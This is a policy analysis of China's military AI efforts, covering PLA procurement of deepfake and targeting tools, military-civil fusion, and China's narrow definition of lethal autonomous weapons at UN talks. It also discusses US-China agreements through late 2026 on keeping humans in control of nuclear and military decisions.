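These tools are arguably stronger evidence of hostile intent than software for finding submarines. Better sonar can benefit a navy that never fires a torpedo, because it makes opponents more cautious. A secret library of fake videos can't deter anyone, so it is useful mainly for deceiving people, which its owner can do at any time without going to war. China has also run disinformation campaigns around Taiwan's elections and published the personal details of nearly 20 Taiwanese military officers whom it accused of spreading separatist propaganda.

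This argument has two weaknesses. First, some of the tools have other uses. PLA units also asked for software to detect deepfakes, and developers need fake samples to train and test it. Second, one request was for portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, so the people to be deceived may be Chinese citizens. Deceiving them would be repression, but it would not be evidence of plans against another country.

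"Hostile" can also mean very different things. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees psychological warfare partly as a way to achieve political goals "without resorting to open conflict". A government that hopes to gain control of Taiwan by demoralizing its people may want these tools because it would prefer not to invade. The requests are therefore fairly strong evidence that China is willing to manipulate foreigners in peacetime, especially alongside what it has already done in Taiwan, but weak evidence that it plans to start a war.

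### How far military-civil fusion reaches

The PLA publishes such sensitive requests partly because it wants bids from companies that have never worked for it. Attracting them is one aim of military-civil fusion (军民融合), China's policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military development. Deng Xiaoping tried something similar from 1978, though he mainly wanted defense factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the current term in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy. Beijing has used the phrase less in public in recent years, but its goals for the defense industry do not appear to have changed.

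CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, argued that fusion was "primarily aspirational", though American officials during Donald Trump's first term often described it as if it were already complete. Inefficient state-owned companies still dominated the defense sector, and only a small share of private firms took part. Many found commercial customers more profitable, and those that wanted military work struggled with licenses and secrecy rules. Investment funds for fusion had announced more than $68.5 billion, but some apparently spent less than they raised.

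Kania and Laskai also rejected the idea that Chinese law obliged every company to take part. They granted that the Party could force a company to hand over technology without a law, but found that the policy relied more on incentives. They pointed out that Chinese experts thought the United States had the highest level of fusion, and that the PLA had set up a small team in the technology hub of Shenzhen that resembled the Pentagon's outreach to Silicon Valley. These parallels call for the same caution as the theorists' borrowed vocabulary.

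Two years later Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, called fusion a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and eventually surpass the United States. This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since a policy can be very important to a government and still be far from finished.

CSET's studies of PLA suppliers appear to conflict. A 2021 study found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. In September 2025, McFaul and colleagues found that 11 of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defense sector. The three state-owned companies with the most contracts were the electronics group CETC, the aerospace group CASC and the arms maker NORINCO.

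The studies counted different things, which explains much of the contradiction. The 2021 study counted each of its 273 suppliers once, while the 2025 study ranked organizations by number of contracts. McFaul and colleagues also credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies, which moves large state groups up the ranking. Of the 338 organizations in their data that had won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts in total, more than either the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. Some probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

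Fusion appears to have widened the PLA's supplier base without displacing its established suppliers. Many RFPs still hinder newcomers by requiring bidders to have operated for at least three years. The PLA is sometimes flexible about a company's age when it badly wants a product, and has sought models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. Established suppliers cause problems too. In November 2025 the PLA suspended four universities from procurement in its Central Theater Command over coordinated bidding, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). Two of them, Beijing Institute of Technology and Harbin Institute of Technology, have long been among its main academic partners.

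McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 award notices for the PLA's AI purchases from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about a fifth.

### From buying to fighting

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is often cited as a skeptic about Chinese AI, sometimes for stronger claims than he has made. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he found that China trailed the United States in every major driver of AI development except access to data, but that comparison is now old. He made a more durable argument in a 2023 article on China's "diffusion deficit", where he wrote that analysts pay too much attention to a country's ability to invent things and too little to its ability to spread them through the economy. He argued that China was much weaker at spreading inventions than at making them.

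*Engines of Power*, Ding's main work on military use, written with Allan Dafoe, compares AI to electricity. Ding and Dafoe expected such general-purpose technologies to change armed forces slowly and in many areas at once, with the largest benefits going to countries that have a broad base of skills and industry. Their argument suggests checking, after a purchase, whether a successful trial spreads from one unit to the rest of the force. It does not mean that Chinese military AI will fail or that Beijing's intentions are peaceful.

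So far there is little public evidence that this has happened with AI for combat. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with news reports and officers' statements. They found many accounts of PLA units using AI in logistics, for instance to run warehouses. They found no concrete applications of AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines, and "only conceptual discussions" of these uses in PLA publications.

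The contrast could partly reflect secrecy. Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much detail as logistics, so a working combat system might well go unreported. Nouwens (2025) concluded in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. But the PLA likes to display new weapons at parades, and the RAND researchers also found PLA experts still writing about missing data and unreliable communications between unmanned systems. The simplest explanation is that the PLA's AI is less mature in combat than in warehouses.

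Even if the equipment works, the PLA might not use it well. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examined the PLA's weaknesses in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS report published in November, using documents and interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere. They expected problems with joint operations, corruption, and a command system that pairs each commander with a political commissar. Xi's purges have also removed many experienced commanders. *Peace Disease* calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" and says the PLA could struggle to find and hit targets it had not planned for.

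These last two weaknesses closely match the RFPs, in which the PLA asks for AI to find submarines and track moving targets. This supports the view that it buys AI largely to catch up. It also means that many requests in one area may indicate weakness there.

More software may not help the PLA much if training is poor, since it has little combat experience to draw on. Its air force last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967. Ma (2026), in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*, recounts from the CSIS report that PLA exercises are often scripted and sometimes falsified, and that Chinese studies have dismissed some pilot training as "nanny-style". An AI system trained on data from such exercises would learn how the PLA performs when it knows what to expect.

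Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses to balance a literature that mostly describes Chinese strengths, and many of their interviewees serve in rival militaries. They also found that the PLA had improved in almost every area. Lee and Bondar (2026), in *Learning Without Bleeding*, trace how the PLA turns lessons from the drone war in Ukraine into training, purchases and changes to its forces.

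Analysts also disagree about the PLA's basic purpose. Timothy Heath of RAND argued in 2025 that it was "fundamentally focused on upholding" Party rule rather than preparing for war, as Egypt Independent reported. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, points to preparations that are hard to reconcile with Heath's view. China has spent years modifying civilian ferries to launch amphibious armored vehicles, building equipment to land forces without a port, and hardening dozens of air bases. The ferry modifications are better evidence of China's intentions toward Taiwan than any of the AI requests, because they have so few other uses.

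## What China says abroad about autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

Chinese officials often tell foreigners that military AI is a danger all countries share. Gregory Allen, an American AI policy analyst, heard this repeatedly on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, when he met diplomats, leaders of military AI research organizations, think tank scholars and company executives. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), he reported that many of them feared an AI arms race. He also found that most of China's leadership saw more military use of AI as inevitable and was "aggressively pursuing it".

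One official told Allen that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a government that risks machines instead of soldiers may be more willing to attack. Others worried about accidental escalation, since countries had no clear norms for using such systems. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank privately favored something like arms control for military robotics and AI in cybersecurity. He doubted this would be easy, because AI is cheap, spreads quickly and is hard to monitor.

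Speakers at the Xiangshan Forum, a defense conference in Beijing, were more enthusiastic that October. Major General Ding Xiangrong, deputy director of the CMC's General Office, said China wanted to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers" by exploiting a military revolution based on information and intelligent technology. The next day Zeng Yi, a senior executive at China's third-largest defense company, predicted that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields. Zeng expected lethal autonomous weapons to be commonplace by 2025 and thought an "AI cluster" might come to dominate command.

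Ding's remarks are better evidence than Zeng's, though less dramatic, because Ding held a post in the body that commands the PLA, while Zeng sold weapons. Ding described catching up, much as the government did in its white paper the following year. Zeng's forecast was also too early. Activists said in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike on their own had appeared in some conflicts, but not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

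### How fear can drive a build-up

International relations scholars explain this mixture of worry and ambition with the "security dilemma". A country arms because it is afraid, and its rival sees the weapons, becomes afraid and arms too. Both end up better armed but no safer, even if neither wants a war.

An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, describes this pattern in AI. American defense leaders began the Third Offset because they feared that China and Russia were catching up, and the program led the PLA to push harder for its own military AI. In 2017 China announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, which strengthened calls for an American AI strategy. The essay warns that this competition could tempt both militaries to compromise on safety.

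The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when countries cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI adds to the problem because much of what matters is software. A satellite can photograph a drone, but as Kania pointed out, the drone's appearance does not show how much it can do without a remote pilot.

Allen was therefore right not to treat the build-up as proof that Chinese officials were lying about their fears. As he noted, countries have often complained about arms races while taking part in them. But the security dilemma doesn't show that China wants only security, since a government planning a war would also fear its opponent's AI. Allen's Chinese contacts also had hopes for AI, which they saw as a cheaper way to threaten American aircraft carriers than building an equivalent fleet. One think tank scholar expected Washington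 to keep spending too much on mature systems and too little on the new ones that could make them obsolete.

A government that feels threatened can reassure its rivals by publishing the limits it places on its own weapons. The Pentagon has a public, though permissive, directive on autonomy in weapons. As of 2020, Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent.

### A ban that almost no weapon would break

China has instead stated its position on LAWS at the United Nations talks on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. In April 2018 its delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A ban on use would still let countries develop, build and stockpile them. The delegation also defined these weapons by five characteristics, which Kania lists:

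- Lethality.
- Autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during "the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination, so that nobody can stop the weapon after starting it.
- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities "exceeding human expectations".

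In 2022 Chinese diplomats used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. They called other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if the weapons complied with the laws of war and humans could suspend them at any time.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition. A shipborne gun that automatically shoots down missiles falls outside it because the crew can switch the gun off. Israel's Harpy drone finds its own target, circling until it detects an enemy radar and then diving into it, but it is excluded because it attacks only radars and does not learn. Even an old-fashioned naval mine is excluded because it does not learn, although it can kill without any human decision, its owner may have no way to disarm it, and it may not distinguish a warship from a ferry.

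The Chinese company Ziyan advertised that its Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone, "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes", and offered it with missiles or machine guns. If it strikes as precisely as advertised, it too would fall outside a ban on indiscriminate weapons. According to CNAS, Ziyan sold the drone to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation at the UN called for a binding treaty "to prevent automated killing by machines". A month later Mark Esper, then US defense secretary, accused Chinese companies of selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous.

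Probably no military would want a weapon that met all five conditions. Commanders want to be able to call off an attack, and the law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A weapon that keeps learning in battle would also give the enemy a chance to teach it the wrong things, as Kania noted. A ban on weapons that meet all five conditions would allow PLA-affiliated laboratories to continue all their work on target recognition.

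The Pentagon's directive uses a much broader definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. That would include the Harpy. The PLA's official dictionary of 2011 also had a broader definition. It defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", which is the kind of weapon that China's diplomats later left out of their definition.

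Allen called the Chinese definition "bizarrely narrow" and considered it the best evidence that Beijing's concern might be insincere. He thought it won China good publicity without restricting its weapons programs. Kania linked it to "legal warfare", the Chinese practice of using law to constrain opponents while avoiding constraints on China itself.

Chinese diplomats defend their approach by saying that countries need to agree on what they are banning before they ban it. A broad definition could also cover defensive systems that many navies already use, or discourage civilian AI research. These are reasonable concerns, but they don't explain why a weapon should have to meet all five conditions. A definition could exempt missile defenses and still cover a drone that finds and attacks people on its own. The diplomats kept the five conditions in 2022, after years of criticism, so careless drafting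 is an unlikely explanation.

The critics are right about the definition's effect, and probably right that China chose it to keep its options open. But that choice is weak evidence of aggressive intent. Kania wrote that China, "like other major powers", did not seem eager to constrain itself, and the United States has also resisted a binding treaty.

### Declarations, votes and the November conference

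In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the same UN convention. The paper urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. The first request was clearly aimed at the United States and repeated a complaint from the 2019 white paper. The second applied to the PLA as well, but the paper proposed no way for other countries to check whether the PLA complied.

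China has been less consistent at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. It endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The following year in Seoul, it declined to endorse a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which the United States and about 60 other countries supported. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign the declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes the American refusal to a wish to protect a technological lead and avoid writing rules with China. China's record suggests that it is more willing to endorse broad principles than detailed commitments, though three summits are limited evidence.

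China also abstained in December 2023 when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Support for new rules has remained high since then. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025) welcomed a resolution, supported by 156 states, that called on the weapons convention's members to complete the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation".

The convention's expert group finished those elements on September 4, 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the group left open whether the agreement would be legally binding and adopted its report by consensus, which means China could have blocked the report but did not.

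The convention's 128 members then met in Geneva in November for a review conference. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to the binding rules that about 100 countries had wanted. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report carried by Geo News, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News puts most of the blame on Russia. Neither report names China as an opponent, and China was not among the seven countries that proposed starting negotiations.

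China's absence from the list of opponents is weak evidence that it supported a binding treaty. Any single member can block a decision, so a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another government blocks it. Beijing could avoid both a treaty and the blame for preventing one. It may instead have been willing to accept a treaty that included its own definition.

### What the nuclear statement covers

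China's most specific public commitment on military AI is that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and US President Joe Biden affirmed this when they met in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

The commitment covers only the order to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that advise a leader on whether to give it. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data, reports that missiles are almost certainly on their way, and recommends firing back. The leader has a few minutes and no way to check the calculation. If the leader follows the recommendation, a human has made the decision and both governments have kept their word, even if the program was wrong.

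This gap matters more as China becomes able to launch its nuclear weapons faster. The Pentagon has reported that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which would let it launch after detecting an attack but before the first warhead lands. A false alarm could then lead China to launch despite its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because its leaders could believe that an enemy had already used them. Some of the Chinese experts in CSET's sample shared this worry about early warning.

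Decision aids on submarines also fall outside the statement. The Hoover Institution essay describes a reported Chinese project to build an AI system that would reduce the mental workload of commanders on nuclear-powered submarines, perhaps by interpreting sonar signals. Many such submarines carry no nuclear weapons, but a commander whose submarine does could misjudge an attack because of a faulty sonar reading.

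The statement also does not restrict conventional weapons, so neither side would break it by sending an autonomous drone to attack a radar or command post that the other uses for both conventional and nuclear operations. The other government might think the attack was meant to disable its nuclear forces.

Neither government can verify the other's compliance. Arms control inspectors can count missiles and silos, but to check this promise they would need to examine the software and procedures of a nuclear command system, which are among a country's most closely guarded secrets. A system that requires human approval to launch could look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and engineers might be able to add or remove that requirement with a software update.

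China probably gave up little by making the promise. The Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and it would have been strange for Xi to hand his most important decision to a machine. The promise is therefore evidence of hardly anything about how much autonomy he would allow in less important weapons. It still has some value because officials and officers in both countries can now cite a public standard if somebody proposes automating a launch.

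### Where the talks stood in late 2026

US President Donald Trump and Xi revived government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, said the meeting had made discussion of AI more pragmatic. At a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. By mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would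 happen after an alert.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the main American spokesman on the talks, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Such testing mostly concerns companies' models, not the PLA's weapons. The governments dealt with military crisis communications separately, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they had agreed to speed up that work.

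Trump and Xi discussed weapons more directly when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. This would extend the 2024 commitment from nuclear weapons to all other military decisions made by AI. But in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major military actions", and then as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone's attack on a single truck, but the other two probably would not, because they are limited to major actions and operations.

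"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". The "micro-decision centers" proposed in PLA Daily that same month would act on rules written in advance, and they would arguably meet Bessent's standard, as would many American systems. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Until they do, Bessent's account is better evidence that both leaders want to look responsible than that either has accepted a limit on weapons.

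That week, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may have meant it, but international rules could also help a country that is behind by slowing the one ahead.

### Fu Ying, Xiao Qian and the unofficial talks

Some Chinese scholars have been calling for limits for years. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, told an international relations conference in Beijing in July 2018 that countries should cooperate to "preemptively prevent the threat of AI". She was then vice-chair of the foreign affairs committee in China's legislature, and went on to lead the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. The center's deputy director, Xiao Qian, has also argued for cooperation with the United States on AI risks.

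Since 2019 CISS has held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Diplomats call such meetings "track two", because the participants do not negotiate for their governments and can discuss ideas that officials are not ready to propose. Their work has included a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful because one government's definition of an autonomous weapon includes the Harpy, while the other's excludes even a naval mine.

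Chinese experts raise these concerns among themselves as well as with foreigners. PLA officers and defense engineers described many of the same dangers in the Chinese-language journals that CSET examined, where they had little reason to tailor their views for Americans. Allen also heard the concern from PLA scholars in private. This makes it harder to dismiss the scholars who speak abroad as a friendly face for a government that does as it likes, though Beijing certainly benefits when Americans hear a reassuring message from someone with Fu's experience.

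The scholars have no authority over weapons. Fu and Xiao do not write the PLA's requirements or decide when a machine may fire, and they may not know the rules, which are secret. They also seem to have fewer allies among engineers than Western campaigners do. Allen saw less concern about military AI among Chinese researchers than among Western ones, though he warned that the evidence was limited.

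Even sincere concern might not lead the PLA to build fewer autonomous weapons. If the PLA follows the advice in the papers CSET sampled, it may put more effort into off switches and testing standards while continuing to buy the weapons. That would reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it would not show whether China was planning a deliberate one.
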